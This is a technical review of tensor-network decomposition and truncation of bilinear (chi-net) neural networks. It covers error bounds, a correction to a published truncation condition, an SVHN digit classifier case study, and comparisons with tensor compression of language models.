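We write f₀ for the embedding, f₁ to f_L for the bilinear layers and f_(L+1) for the unembedding. The number fᵢ[a; j, m] is the coefficient of the product of inputs j and m in output a of layer i. We first symmetrise each layer, so that swapping j and m leaves the coefficient unchanged. The two branches below a layer are then interchangeable, so one calculation covers both.

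```
Orthogonalise, from input to output
  for i = 0, 1, ..., L
      flatten f_i into a matrix and factor it as R Q
      replace f_i with Q
      apply R to every input of f_(i+1)

Compute the Gram matrices, from output to input
  G_(L+1) = (transpose of f_(L+1)) times f_(L+1)
  for i = L, ..., 1
      G_i[j,k] = sum over a, b and m of
                 f_i[a; j,m] * G_(i+1)[a,b] * f_i[b; k,m]

Diagonalise
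  for i = 1, ..., L+1
      find the eigenvectors of G_i, largest eigenvalue first

Truncate
  for i = 1, ..., L+1
      U = matrix whose columns are the first r_i eigenvectors
      apply the transpose of U to the output of f_(i-1)
      apply U to every input of f_i
```

Gᵢ belongs to the bond between fᵢ₋₁ and fᵢ, and rᵢ is the number of directions to keep there.

The RQ decomposition writes a matrix as a triangular matrix R times a matrix Q whose rows are perpendicular and have length one. A layer with h inputs and h outputs flattens into a matrix with h rows and h² columns. The algorithm keeps Q in the layer and multiplies R into both inputs of the next layer, so the function doesn't change. After it has repeated this through the network, every part except the unembedding has perpendicular rows of length one. At any bond, the branch below contributes one tensor for each direction, and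 these tensors are also perpendicular with norm one, so a direction can no longer look strong just because an earlier layer scaled it up.

The Gram matrix measures how the rest of the network uses each direction. In a tensor diagram, it is the network joined to its mirror image with one bond left open. Each diagonal entry is the squared norm of the rest of the network's tensor for one direction, and each off-diagonal entry measures the overlap between two directions. Computing the matrix from the full tensor would be infeasible for a deep network, but after orthogonalisation each branch cancels with its mirror image, leaving only the short sum in the listing. The index m, shared by both copies of fᵢ, marks where the neighbouring branch cancelled.

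The first Gram matrix, at the unembedding, gives all output scores equal weight. To find the directions that matter for a single class, we can keep only that class's row of the unembedding and repeat the steps from there, because the orthogonalisation of the earlier layers doesn't depend on the unembedding. It may help to subtract the average row from every row first, because raising all the scores equally adds to the norm without changing the probabilities.

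The eigenvalues of Gᵢ are the squared singular values of the whole tensor when it is cut at that bond. At every bond they add up to the squared Frobenius norm of the whole tensor, which is a convenient check on an implementation. The eigenvectors become the new coordinates of the bond, ordered by importance. This change of coordinates is another choice of M, so the network computes exactly the same function until we drop some of the coordinates.

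ODT adapts an established method. Grasedyck (2009), in *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors*, defined a singular value decomposition for tree-shaped networks that reduces to the ordinary SVD when the tensor is a matrix. Grelier and colleagues give a truncation algorithm with the same steps as ODT. It orthogonalises the network towards the root, computes Gram matrices on the way back, then performs truncated eigendecompositions. The χ-net version needs only one Gram matrix per layer, because all copies of a layer share it.

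### The two-layer example

Start from the rescaled version of the network, with h₂ = 10x₂² and y = h₁² + 0.001·h₂². Flattened, layer one has the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 10). The RQ decomposition takes out the factor of 10:

```
R            Q
1    0       1   0   0   0
0   10       0   0   0   1
```

Applying R to both inputs of layer two multiplies the coefficient of h₂² by 100, from 0.001 to 0.1. This recovers the first version of the network, and any other rescaling of h₂ would have given the same result. Layer two has a single row, (1, 0, 0, 0.1), whose length is √1.01, and that factor moves up to the output.

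The Gram matrix of the bond between the layers is

```
1    0
0    0.01
```

The entries are the squares of 1 and 0.1, the coefficients of h₁² and h₂² in the output. The two directions rank equally based on layer one alone, but with the Gram matrix h₁ ranks above h₂ by a factor of 10 in singular values, or 100 in eigenvalues.

The matrix is already diagonal here, so the example doesn't yet show what the eigenvectors are for. Suppose that training had produced the mixed coordinates (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2, with a second layer to match. The Gram matrix would be

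```
0.505   0.495
0.495   0.505
```

The eigenvalues are still 1 and 0.01, and projecting the mixed coordinates onto the eigenvectors, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, recovers h₁ and h₂. The diagonal alone would suggest that the two mixed coordinates matter equally.

Dropping the second direction leaves y = x₁⁴. The missing part of the tensor has norm 0.1 and the whole has norm 1.005, so the relative error is about 10%. The error in the output depends on the input:

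| Input (x₁, x₂) | Original output | Truncated output | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1 | 9% |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 100% |

ODT ranks h₂ last even if most real inputs resemble (0, 1), because the Gram matrix, like a single layer's spectrum, is computed without data. The Gram matrix does correct for how the network divides its weights between layers.

### Bounding the error

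Truncating a bond is a projection: it keeps the part of the tensor along the chosen directions and removes the rest. Let T be the whole tensor, and let A and B be the projections at two different bonds. The part that A removes is perpendicular to everything A keeps, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖T − ABT‖² = ‖T − AT‖² + ‖A(T − BT)‖²

A projection never makes anything longer, so the last term is at most ‖T − BT‖². The squared error from both projections together is therefore no larger than the sum of their separate squared errors. The same argument works for any number of projections. The separate squared error at a bond is the sum of the eigenvalues dropped there.

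For a χ-net, we have to count every copy of a bond in the tree. With three layers, there are 15:

| Bond | Copies |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 8 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 4 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 2 |
| Layer 3 to unembedding | 1 |

If dᵢ is the sum of the eigenvalues dropped from Gᵢ, then

squared error ≤ 8d₁ + 4d₂ + 2d₃ + d₄

In general there are 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 copies. To keep the relative error below ε, it is enough to drop at most a fraction ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of the eigenvalue total at each bond. With three layers and an error of 10%, that is 0.01/15, or about 0.07%. With ten layers there are 2,047 copies, and the fraction falls to about 0.0005%. We could also drop more at the bond below the unembedding, which counts only once, and less near the input, with the same guarantee.

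The actual error can be smaller than the bound. In the two-layer example, h₂ is on a bond with two copies, so the bound on the squared error is 2 × 0.01. This allows a relative error of up to 14%, but the actual error was 10%.

Grelier and colleagues also compare the error with the smallest achievable with the same bond sizes. Truncating a single bond by SVD gives the smallest possible error for that bond, so an approximation that limits all the bonds at once can't have a smaller error. The squared error after truncating every bond is therefore at most the optimal squared error multiplied by the number of projections. For a three-layer χ-net this factor is 15, so the error itself is at most 3.9 times the optimum. That isn't a strong guarantee, but *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a list of open questions from a workshop, reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known to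 improve on this kind of bound for all tensors, for any type of tree.

### A mistake in the printed condition

Dooms and colleagues state a different condition for a relative error of at most ε. They use the squared Frobenius norm of the Gram matrix where the bound above has the sum of its eigenvalues:

‖Gᵢ‖² − ‖Gᵢ′‖² ≤ ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) · ‖Gᵢ‖²

Here Gᵢ′ is the truncated Gram matrix. The squared Frobenius norm of a symmetric matrix is the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix are themselves squared singular values, so the printed condition compares fourth powers of singular values. This understates the relative size of small directions, so the condition allows us to drop too many.

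The two-layer example shows that the guarantee can fail. Dropping h₂ removes 0.0001 from a squared Frobenius norm of 1.0001, a loss of about 0.01%. A two-layer network has 7 projections, so for ε = 0.03 the condition permits a loss of 0.03²/7, or about 0.013%. The condition therefore holds and the error should be at most 3%, but it is 10%.

The mistake probably comes from the paper describing the Gram matrix's eigenvalues as singular values. The printed condition would be right if they were singular values. Replacing ‖Gᵢ‖² with the sum of the eigenvalues corrects the condition and matches the one that Grelier and colleagues use in a paper that Dooms and colleagues cite for their proof.

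Squares and fourth powers rank the directions in the same order, but the choice between them changes how many we can drop for a given guarantee. The difference is greatest when the singular values have a long tail. Suppose a bond has one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.1. The tail accounts for half of the sum of squares, but only 1% of the sum of fourth powers.

### From coefficients to outputs

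The bound limits the error in the coefficients of the unfolded tensor. To turn it into a limit on the output, we use the fact that the network multiplies this tensor by 2ᴸ copies of the input. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the output can change by at most

(norm of the coefficient error) × (length of the input)^(2ᴸ)

The length includes the constant 1, so it is never below 1. For three layers the power is 8. With a coefficient error of 0.01, the limits are:

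| Length of input | Largest possible change in output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 43 million |

The last row is realistic for images, because a 32 × 32 greyscale image with every pixel at 0.5 has a length of about 16. The largest possible output for a network with a given norm grows at the same rate as the limit, so the limit is still small relative to it. But a trained network's outputs may be far below that maximum, in which case the limit is useless for deciding whether a prediction could change.

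It isn't always too pessimistic. In the two-layer example, the coefficient error is 0.1 and the input (0, 1) has length 1, so the output can change by at most 0.1. It changes by exactly that much. At (0, 2), both the limit and the actual change are 0.1 × 2⁴ = 1.6. (That network has no constant input.)

The trees of Grelier and colleagues don't have this gap between coefficients and outputs. Each leaf receives a different variable, the variables are statistically independent, and the functions applied to each variable are orthonormal, so the squared norm of the tensor equals the mean squared output. A 10% error in the coefficients is then also a 10% error in the output, measured as a root mean square over the inputs.

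All the leaves of a χ-net receive the same vector, so their inputs are not independent. If the four leaves of the two-layer example received independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, the mean squared output would equal the squared norm, 1.01. With the same Gaussian input at every leaf, the mean squared output is about 108. Symmetrising one layer at a time also leaves some redundancy in a deep stack, so some of the norm may belong to coefficients that cancel in the function.

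An alternative is to bound the output error directly, as Eigel and colleagues do for networks made of tensor-train layers. They compress each layer separately and track how later layers amplify the error. The amplification depends on each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify the difference between two inputs.

For a polynomial layer, this number depends on how large the inputs can be. Suppose three layers each square a single number. If the input stays between −1 and 1, layers two and three can each double an error, so an error of 0.01 in layer one's output grows to about 0.04 at most. If the input can reach 2, layer two receives values of up to 4 and can magnify an error 8 times, and layer three receives values of up to 16 and can magnify it 32 times. The same error of 0.01 can then grow to about 2.6.

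Eigel and colleagues therefore have to assume bounded inputs, and they suggest estimating some of the quantities by random sampling. Their guarantee covers the average output error over a chosen distribution of inputs. ODT doesn't require choosing a distribution, but its guarantee covers only the coefficients. Someone who wants to shrink a network for known data would probably find the guarantee on outputs more useful. They could also measure accuracy after truncation, as Dooms and colleagues do with their digit classifier.

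### Time and memory

ODT processes each layer once on the way up and once on the way down, without building the unfolded tensor. Its running time is therefore proportional to the number of layers, even though the number of branches in the tree grows exponentially.

In each layer, the most expensive steps are the RQ decomposition of an h × h² matrix, moving R into the next layer, and computing the Gram matrix, where h is the bond size. Each takes about h⁴ operations. Finding the eigenvectors takes only about h³, so the total for L layers is on the order of L·h⁴. With h = 256, h⁴ is about 4 billion operations per layer, which is little work for a modern processor. With h = 4,096, it is about 280 trillion, which is still manageable on a GPU.

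Memory is the harder limit, as Dooms and colleagues note. ODT converts each layer into a full h × h × h tensor:

| Bond size h | One full tensor in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|
| 256 | 67 MB |
| 512 | 537 MB |
| 4,096 | 275 GB |

A bilinear layer made of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes up 134 MB, so the conversion makes it about 2,000 times larger. Storing each symmetric pair of coefficients once would reduce the 275 GB to about 137 GB, which still exceeds the memory of most single GPUs.

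It should be possible to rank the directions without the full tensors. For their similarity measure, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues work out a recursion for bilinear layers that uses only matrix products. They apply it to a pair of networks, but it also works for a network paired with itself. Let B hold the inner products between the tensors that a branch contributes at a bond, starting with the identity matrix at the input. For a symmetrised layer with weights W, V and P, the matrix for the next bond is

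½ P[(WBWᵀ) ⊙ (VBVᵀ) + (WBVᵀ) ⊙ (VBWᵀ)]Pᵀ

The researchers leave out the ½, which cancels in their similarity score. For a single unit that computes x₁x₂, the first product in the square brackets is 1 and the second is 0, so the result is ½. This is the squared norm of the unit's interaction matrix, whose two nonzero entries are both 0.5.

B describes the branch below a bond, and the Gram matrix G describes the rest of the network. We compute G with similar matrix products, using B to account for the neighbouring branches, which no longer cancel. The eigenvalues of BG are the squared singular values that ODT finds, even if we never orthogonalise the network. In the rescaled example, B is diag(1, 100) and G is diag(1, 0.0001), so BG is diag(1, 0.01), as before.

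With 4,096 hidden units, each of these matrices takes 67 MB instead of 275 GB, and the number of operations falls from the order of h⁴ to h³. A researcher can still compute any individual interaction matrix from W, V and P. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the recursion to compare networks but don't report using it to truncate any, so the saving is so far theoretical.

Rounding also limits how small a singular value the algorithm can detect. Gram matrices contain squared singular values, and 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so the square of a singular value below roughly 1/4,000 of the largest is lost in the rounding error. This hardly matters for deciding what to drop, but an apparent zero at the end of the spectrum may be a small nonzero value. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic would distinguish the two, but would use twice the memory.

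## Low-rank structure and compression in a three-layer digit classifier

Dooms and colleagues tried ODT on a χ-net that classifies digits in small photographs from the SVHN (Street View House Numbers) dataset. They chose SVHN as a middle ground between MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, which a linear model can already solve, and ImageNet, which needs much larger networks. A linear model classifies only 23% of SVHN images correctly.

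### The network and its accuracy

The researchers converted the photographs to greyscale, so each one is a list of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. The embedding maps these to 256 numbers, three bilinear layers keep that width, and the unembedding produces ten class scores. They trained the network for 20 passes through the data, then did the same with other depths and with ReLU networks:

| Hidden layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Gap in percentage points |
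|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

Dooms and colleagues claim "equal accuracy" in their abstract, but the phrase in their appendix, "near-accuracy parity", fits the table better. With three layers, the χ-net makes about 15% more errors than the ReLU network. SVHN has about 26,000 test images, so the gap is around 500 images, which is too large to explain by the choice of test images. The ReLU network is more accurate at every depth, and with one layer it beats the three-layer χ-net. The researchers give one accuracy for each network, so we don't know how much accuracy varies between training runs.

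Neither kind of network is accurate by current standards. Convolutional networks, with and without activation functions, have scored over 97% on the same dataset. The structure described below is therefore that of a fairly weak classifier, and a more accurate one might be structured differently.

### What layer-by-layer SVD misses

The three-layer network has four bonds. Dooms and colleagues measured the effective dimension of each, first with an SVD of the layer below it and then with ODT:

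| Bond | Layer-by-layer SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Both columns describe the same trained weights. Most of the directions that each layer writes to hardly matter to the layers above, but only a method that takes the later layers into account can reveal this. No layer looks low-rank on its own, because each writes to many directions with similar strength.

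Some of the contrast comes from the architecture rather than training. The last bond leads to ten class scores, so the whole tensor's rank there can't exceed 10, whatever the weights are. The 5.7 should therefore be compared with a maximum of 10 rather than 256.

The constant input also lowers the effective dimension. Every term in a three-layer χ-net has eight factors, and a term that uses only two pixel features has 1s in the other six places. If all the terms were like that, the constant would account for 75% of the squared norm at the lowest bond, and the effective dimension would be small even if the network used hundreds of pixel features. When Dooms and colleagues leave out the constant, they get an effective dimension of about 14 for all layers, which they think reflects the complexity of the dataset. It can't be 14 at the last bond, though, where the limit is 10. Fourteen is a better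 estimate than 2.1 of how many patterns the network uses, and it's still a small fraction of 256.

There may be a problem with the scale of the ODT column. Effective dimension is normally computed from singular values, but these numbers make more sense if the researchers used squared singular values, which are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrices. If the constant has a share p of the squared norm and the other directions have an effective dimension of 14, then using squares gives a total of

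1 / (p² + (1 − p)²/14)

This equals 2.1 when p is 68.5%. The lowest bond has eight copies in the tree, so on average 8 × 31.5%, or about 2.5, of them carry something other than the constant. We can repeat this for the next two bonds, and also for the version with plain singular values:

| Bond | Copies in the tree | Non-constant copies, if the figures use squares | Non-constant copies, if they don't |
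|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

A layer needs at least one non-constant input to produce a non-constant output, so the count can't fall as we move down towards the pixels. Without squares it falls from 1.4 to 0.1, which is impossible.

Squaring makes small singular values even smaller, which lowers the effective dimension. With unsquared values, the first three ODT figures would be at least 9, 11 and 15. If the SVD column uses unsquared values, the table overstates the contrast between the two methods. The contrast is probably still large, because in the spectra that Dooms and colleagues plot, the ODT values drop to almost zero immediately while the SVD values have very long tails. The same plot for an untrained network would be useful, but they don't report one.

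### Two nearly linear layers

After ODT, the interaction matrices of the first two layers are mostly empty, apart from the row and column for the constant. Dooms and colleagues report that these constant interactions make up about 90% of the norm. An entry in that row or column multiplies a feature by 1, which makes it a linear term, so the first two layers mostly add features together.

This doesn't mean that they behave linearly on 90% of images, or that 90% of their output is linear. Consider a layer that computes 4x + x². Its interaction matrix is

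```
        1    x
1       0    2
x       2    1
```

The squared entries add up to 9, and the constant's row and column account for 8 of that, or 89%. But the two terms contribute very different amounts depending on x:

| x | Linear term | Quadratic term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 40 | 100 |

The constant is always 1, but a greyscale image can have a length of around 16, so some features could easily be large enough for the quadratic terms to matter.

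The accuracies are better evidence that the multiplications in the first two layers contribute little. If both layers were exactly linear, we could merge them with the embedding, leaving a network with one bilinear layer. A χ-net trained with one bilinear layer reaches 83.8%, compared with 85.4% for three, so the extra multiplications add about 1.6 points. ReLU networks gain the same amount from two extra layers, so the small benefit of depth may have more to do with SVHN than with χ-nets.

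Two layers of this network are nearly linear, but the network as a whole is not, because the remaining multiplication is essential. One bilinear layer raises the accuracy from the linear model's 23% to 83.8%, probably because house numbers can be light on dark or dark on light. A linear template that gives a white 3 a high score gives a black 3 a low one, but squaring the match makes both scores high.

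A direct test would be to set everything outside the constant's row and column to zero in the first two layers and measure the accuracy again. Dooms and colleagues don't report doing this. They say deeper models may have complex interactions across several layers, which would be harder to interpret. The SVHN model provides little evidence about that case, since it relies mostly on one multiplication.

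### Tracing digits back to pixels

The near-linearity avoids a problem in Pearce and colleagues' workshop paper, where tracing every product back through the layers multiplied the number of eigenvectors.

Dooms and colleagues follow only the linear terms. For the digit 5, for example, they combine the last layer with the unembedding's weights for 5 to get one interaction matrix, then find its eigenvectors. The constant's row in each of the first two layers works as an ordinary matrix, so they can carry an eigenvector back through both layers and the embedding by matrix multiplication. The result has one number for each pixel.

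The strongest eigenvector for each digit looks like a typical example of that digit. For the digits 2, 5 and 8, the researchers also show several weaker ones. The second positive eigenvector usually matches the digit's most noticeable stroke, often through a pattern of light and dark stripes that tolerates small shifts in the stroke's position. Negative eigenvectors tend to match strokes that would turn the digit into a different one. For 5, they match a stroke that would close the top part and make the digit look like a 9.

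These images come entirely from the weights, and they are much more readable than one might expect from a three-layer network. But each is an approximation that leaves out the products in the first two layers. Dooms and colleagues judge the patterns by eye and don't measure how much of an eigenvector's response to real photographs the traced image accounts for. A later section covers how they use the patterns to explain a single prediction.

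The embedding is also readable after ODT, with its most important rows looking like edge detectors and rough digits. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues point out in *Deep Interpretable Models*, a web summary of the work, that ODT aims only for low rank, yet the first two layers also turn out sparse, with each output combining a handful of features. The last layer is dense but still low-rank. The algorithm doesn't guarantee sparsity, and their online tutorial, CompInterp, recommends combining such decompositions with methods that look for sparsity directly.

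### Removing directions

ODT ranks the directions at each bond. Dooms and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked ones and found that they could remove about 70% of the dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop.

Removing 70% of the directions from a bond of size 256 leaves about 77, and removing 90% leaves about 26, both well above the effective dimension of 14. In the researchers' plots, a handful of directions hold nearly all of the tensor's norm, so those ranked between 26 and 77 hold almost none. Removing them still lowers accuracy slightly, so a direction's share of the norm is a good but imperfect guide to how much it matters for accuracy in this classifier.

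After about 90% of the dimensions have been removed, the loss dips before rising steeply. Dooms and colleagues are uncertain why, but suggest that the network may have a backbone that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations. Removing part of the tail could unbalance the network, while removing all of it would help.

Work on language models uses a similar idea. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes LASER, a method that deletes the small singular values of individual weight matrices and can improve a model's reasoning. LASER's developers think this removes noise. They hypothesize that the deleted directions hold competing answers that drown out weakly learned facts.

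However, the dip in the χ-net's loss might only reflect lower confidence. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The loss is 4.6 when the network gives the correct digit a probability of 1% and 2.3 when it gives it 10%, although the prediction may be wrong in both cases. If truncation shrinks the scores, the network becomes less confident, and its loss can fall even if it recognises digits no better. That would fit with the accuracy, which is already slightly lower at this point. One could test this by rescaling the scores of both the full and the truncated network to minimise the loss on held-out images. If the dip disappears after rescaling, the difference in confidence explains it.

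### From dimensions to weights

Removing 70% of the dimensions removes less than 70% of the weights. A middle layer of this network consists of two matrices, each with 256 rows and 257 columns (256 inputs and the constant), or about 131,600 weights in total. After truncation, the layer has 77 inputs and 77 outputs but still computes 256 products internally, so it needs two 256 × 77 matrices to form the products and a third to mix them into 77 outputs.

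ODT itself produces a full tensor for each layer, with 77³ entries. That is more than three times as many weights as the original layer had:

| Directions kept | Weights in factored form | Weights as a dense tensor |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (original) | 131,600 | 16.8 million |
| 77 | 59,000 | 456,500 |
| 26 | 20,000 | 17,600 |

Cutting 70% of the dimensions saves 55% of the layer's weights if the layer stays in factored form. The dense tensor is smaller than the original layer only if we keep 50 directions or fewer. Storing each symmetric pair of coefficients once would roughly halve the dense tensor's size, but at 77 directions it still wouldn't be smaller than the original layer. The embedding is a single matrix, so it shrinks in proportion to the dimensions kept, from about 262,000 weights to 79,000.

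A network trained with 77 dimensions from the start would need about 12,000 weights in each middle layer, a fifth of the truncated layer's 59,000. Dooms and colleagues don't report how accurate such a network would be. If the network reached 85% accuracy, truncation would have no advantage for making a small model, although truncation would still show which directions a large model uses.

### Compressing ordinary networks with tensors

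Most work on tensors and compression uses tensorisation, which gives each large weight matrix of an ordinary network a tensor network of its own. In an example from Hamreras and colleagues, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix becomes a tensor with six indices of size 10, three for the input and three for the output. A chain of three small tensors with bonds of size 20 then approximates it:

(10 × 10 × 20) + (20 × 10 × 10 × 20) + (20 × 10 × 10) = 44,000

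The original has a million weights, so this cuts the number of weights by 95.6%, if the approximation is good enough. People usually compute the small tensors with repeated SVDs, then train the network further to recover the accuracy lost in the approximation.

The bond sizes here depend little on the matrix's ordinary rank. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has full rank, so SVD can't compress it, but a chain with bonds of size 1 represents it exactly with 300 numbers. Conversely, a matrix of low rank may need large bonds. Tensorisation therefore works well only if the weights have structure along the chosen indices. *Deep Tree Tensor Networks* points out that tensors used only to compress an existing network, unlike those in networks like χ-nets, lose their ability to capture interactions among very many features.

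Tensor methods can greatly reduce the number of weights in small models. Hamreras and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST in ordinary and tensorised form. The tensorised version had 70% fewer weights (19,002 instead of 63,050), and its accuracy was 97.8% instead of 98.2%. *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition* (2026) reports that a small GPT-2-style model kept 97.7% of its token-prediction accuracy with 18.8% of its weights.

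The best-known result on a large model comes from CompactifAI, a product of Multiverse Computing, where two of the Hamreras paper's three authors work. *A Practical Tensor-Network Compression Pipeline for Production-Scale Large Language Models* (2026) reports that CompactifAI reduced the parameters of LLaMA-2 7B by about 70% and its memory by about 93%, with a loss of a few percent in accuracy. In *Multiverse Computing CompactifAI*, Fovet and Chamoli (2025) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B for the consulting company Sopra Steria and found that it kept its accuracy and needed much less computation.

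These results don't isolate the effect of the tensors, because CompactifAI combines them with other techniques, including quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Quantisation from 16 bits to 4 would alone save 75% of the memory.

Studies that separate the techniques are less favourable. Zagitov and colleagues compared tensor methods with matrix methods on four language models with 6 to 30 billion parameters. At equal compression, the tensor methods were never better. When the researchers saved about 17% of the bits in GPT-J 6B, a combination that used SVD for the MLPs had a perplexity of about 19, while combinations that used tensor trains exceeded 28. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) Simple rounding to 8 or 4 bits saved about as much with no visible damage. The researchers deliberately kept the repair training brief,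 so longer training might help.

Beatini, Maronese and Rodolà (2026), in *Activation-Aware Weight Tensorization*, replaced one matrix at a time in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also tried a version that uses data. Before decomposing a matrix, it multiplies each column by the typical size of the corresponding input on real text, and it undoes the scaling afterwards. This makes the approximation more accurate for inputs that tend to be large. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average perplexities were:

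| Compression of the matrix | Original model | Tensor network | Tensor network with scaling | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8.64 | 8.79 | 8.76 | 8.71 |
| 4× | 8.64 | 8.90 | 8.85 | 8.81 |
| 6× | 8.64 | 8.97 | 8.93 | 8.87 |

The differences are small because only one matrix changes. When Beatini and colleagues replaced all seven matrices in each of the last two blocks, scaling, which takes the data into account, lowered the perplexity by much more, 7.7 to 11.7.

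This matters for ODT, which also minimises error in the weights without using data. Zagitov and colleagues describe single weights in some language models that contribute almost nothing to the matrix's norm, but whose removal ruins the model. To restore one such weight in LLaMA 2 7B, SVD had to keep at least 1,500 directions. ODT has an advantage over these methods because it measures error in the whole network's tensor instead of in one matrix. But it would still discard a direction with a tiny norm and a large effect on real inputs. The χ-net apparently has few such directions, since it still works after losing 70% of its dimensions, but a language model might have more.

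Dooms and colleagues say they are working on using the dataset in the decomposition. Their website, CompInterp (2025), also mentions work on extending the methods to convolutional networks and transformers.

### Does compression make a network easier to read?

Hamreras and colleagues argue that tensorising a layer helps interpretability because the bonds inside it can be inspected too. They tested this on an MNIST classifier containing a chain of two tensors with a bond of size 32. For each of the 32 bond features, they took the 100 test images with the highest values and the 100 with the lowest, and found the share of the most common digit in each group. The higher of the two shares averaged 83% across the features, and for several features it was 100%.

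That result is less impressive when compared with an ordinary network's. The researchers replaced the chain with two plain linear layers joined by 32 numbers and repeated the measurement. The average was 93%, and accuracy on the task was almost the same. In both networks, most features responded to several digits unless the threshold for a response was very high. Hamreras and colleagues conclude that tensorised layers aren't inherently more selective, and that their advantage is that they have more internal structure to examine.

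The same chain can be rewritten in many equivalent ways, which they also count as an advantage. But this gauge freedom makes the 32 individual features partly arbitrary, and ODT has to remove it before its rankings are meaningful. An analysis needs some reason to prefer one set of coordinates, and the usual procedure for compressing a matrix is based only on that matrix, not on how the rest of the network uses it.

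In the χ-net, the readable patterns appear when ODT changes the coordinates, before it deletes anything. Truncation then removes the lowest-ranked directions. The smaller network is easier to study, but shrinking a χ-net in another way might not make it any more readable.

Other kinds of compression don't seem to make models much easier to interpret either. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, studied language models after quantisation and after pruning, which deletes weights. Sparse autoencoders trained on the original model worked almost as well on the compressed one as newly trained ones, which suggests that the features had hardly changed. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) argues that extreme pruning can make a network harder to interpret even when it stays accurate, because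 each remaining neuron has to represent more features.

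## When different weights compute the same function

A pattern in a network's weights may reflect the function the network computes or only how those particular weights compute it. ODT removes one source of this ambiguity, the arbitrary choice of coordinates at each bond. But a deep network's weights can also change in ways that preserve the function and that ODT doesn't correct for. These changes affect both ODT's rankings and comparisons between networks.

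### Changes that make no difference

We can change the weights of a bilinear layer P(Wx ⊙ Vx) in several ways without changing what the network computes:

| Change | Example | Effect on the unfolded tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Swap two hidden units along with their columns of P | None |
| Scaling | Double a row of W and halve the same row of V | None |
| New bond coordinates | Multiply a layer's output by M and the next layer's inputs by M⁻¹ | None |
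| Reordering of input copies | Swap W and V | Entries move to other positions |

Permutation alone rules out directly comparing the weights of separately trained networks, since 256 hidden units can be ordered in about 10⁵⁰⁷ ways. Working with the whole tensor removes the ambiguity due to permutation, scaling and bond coordinates, but not the ambiguity due to reordering.

The polynomial x₁²x₂ can be written as a tensor with three indices, one for each copy of the input. Its coefficient can go in position 112, 121 or 211, and any three numbers in these positions that add up to 1 give the same function. Symmetrisation puts ⅓ in each position, which leaves only one possible tensor. In general, every polynomial whose terms all have the same degree corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor. Appending a constant 1 to the input extends this to polynomials with lower-degree terms. Two multilinear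 networks therefore compute the same function if and only if their fully symmetrised tensors are equal.

### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this correspondence to compare networks. Their tensor similarity is the cosine similarity of two symmetrised tensors A and B:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 exactly when one network's outputs are a positive multiple of the other's. We can also compute it for a single output, such as the one for the digit 9, or compare a network with the difference between two others.

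For a stack of bilinear layers, the calculation goes from input to output and never builds the full tensors. It is the two-network version of the recursion that could save memory in ODT. Start with G equal to the identity matrix, and update it at each layer:

G ← ½ P_A[(W_A G W_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G V_Bᵀ) + (W_A G V_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G W_Bᵀ)]P_Bᵀ

After the last layer, the sum of G's diagonal entries is ⟨A, B⟩. Running the same procedure on each network paired with itself gives the norms.

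For example, let one network compute x₁x₂, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and let the other compute x₁(x₁ + x₂), with w′ = (1, 0) and v′ = (1, 1). The recursion gives

½[(w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′)] = ½[1·1 + 1·0] = ½

The squared norms are ½ and 3/2, so the similarity is ½/√¾, or about 0.58.

### What the score means on random inputs

A related weight-space product equals the average agreement between the networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs. We can derive this for two quadratic functions, f(x) = xᵀAx and g(x) = xᵀBx, with symmetric A and B. Suppose the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying the outputs and averaging gives

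mean of f(x)g(x) = Σ AᵢⱼBₖₗ · mean(xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ)

where the sum runs over all four indices. The mean on the right is zero unless the indices match up in pairs. They can do this in three ways: i = j and k = l, i = k and j = l, or i = l and j = k. A Gaussian mean is the number of these pairings that hold. For x₁²x₂² only one holds, and the mean is 1. For x₁⁴ all three hold, and the mean is 3.

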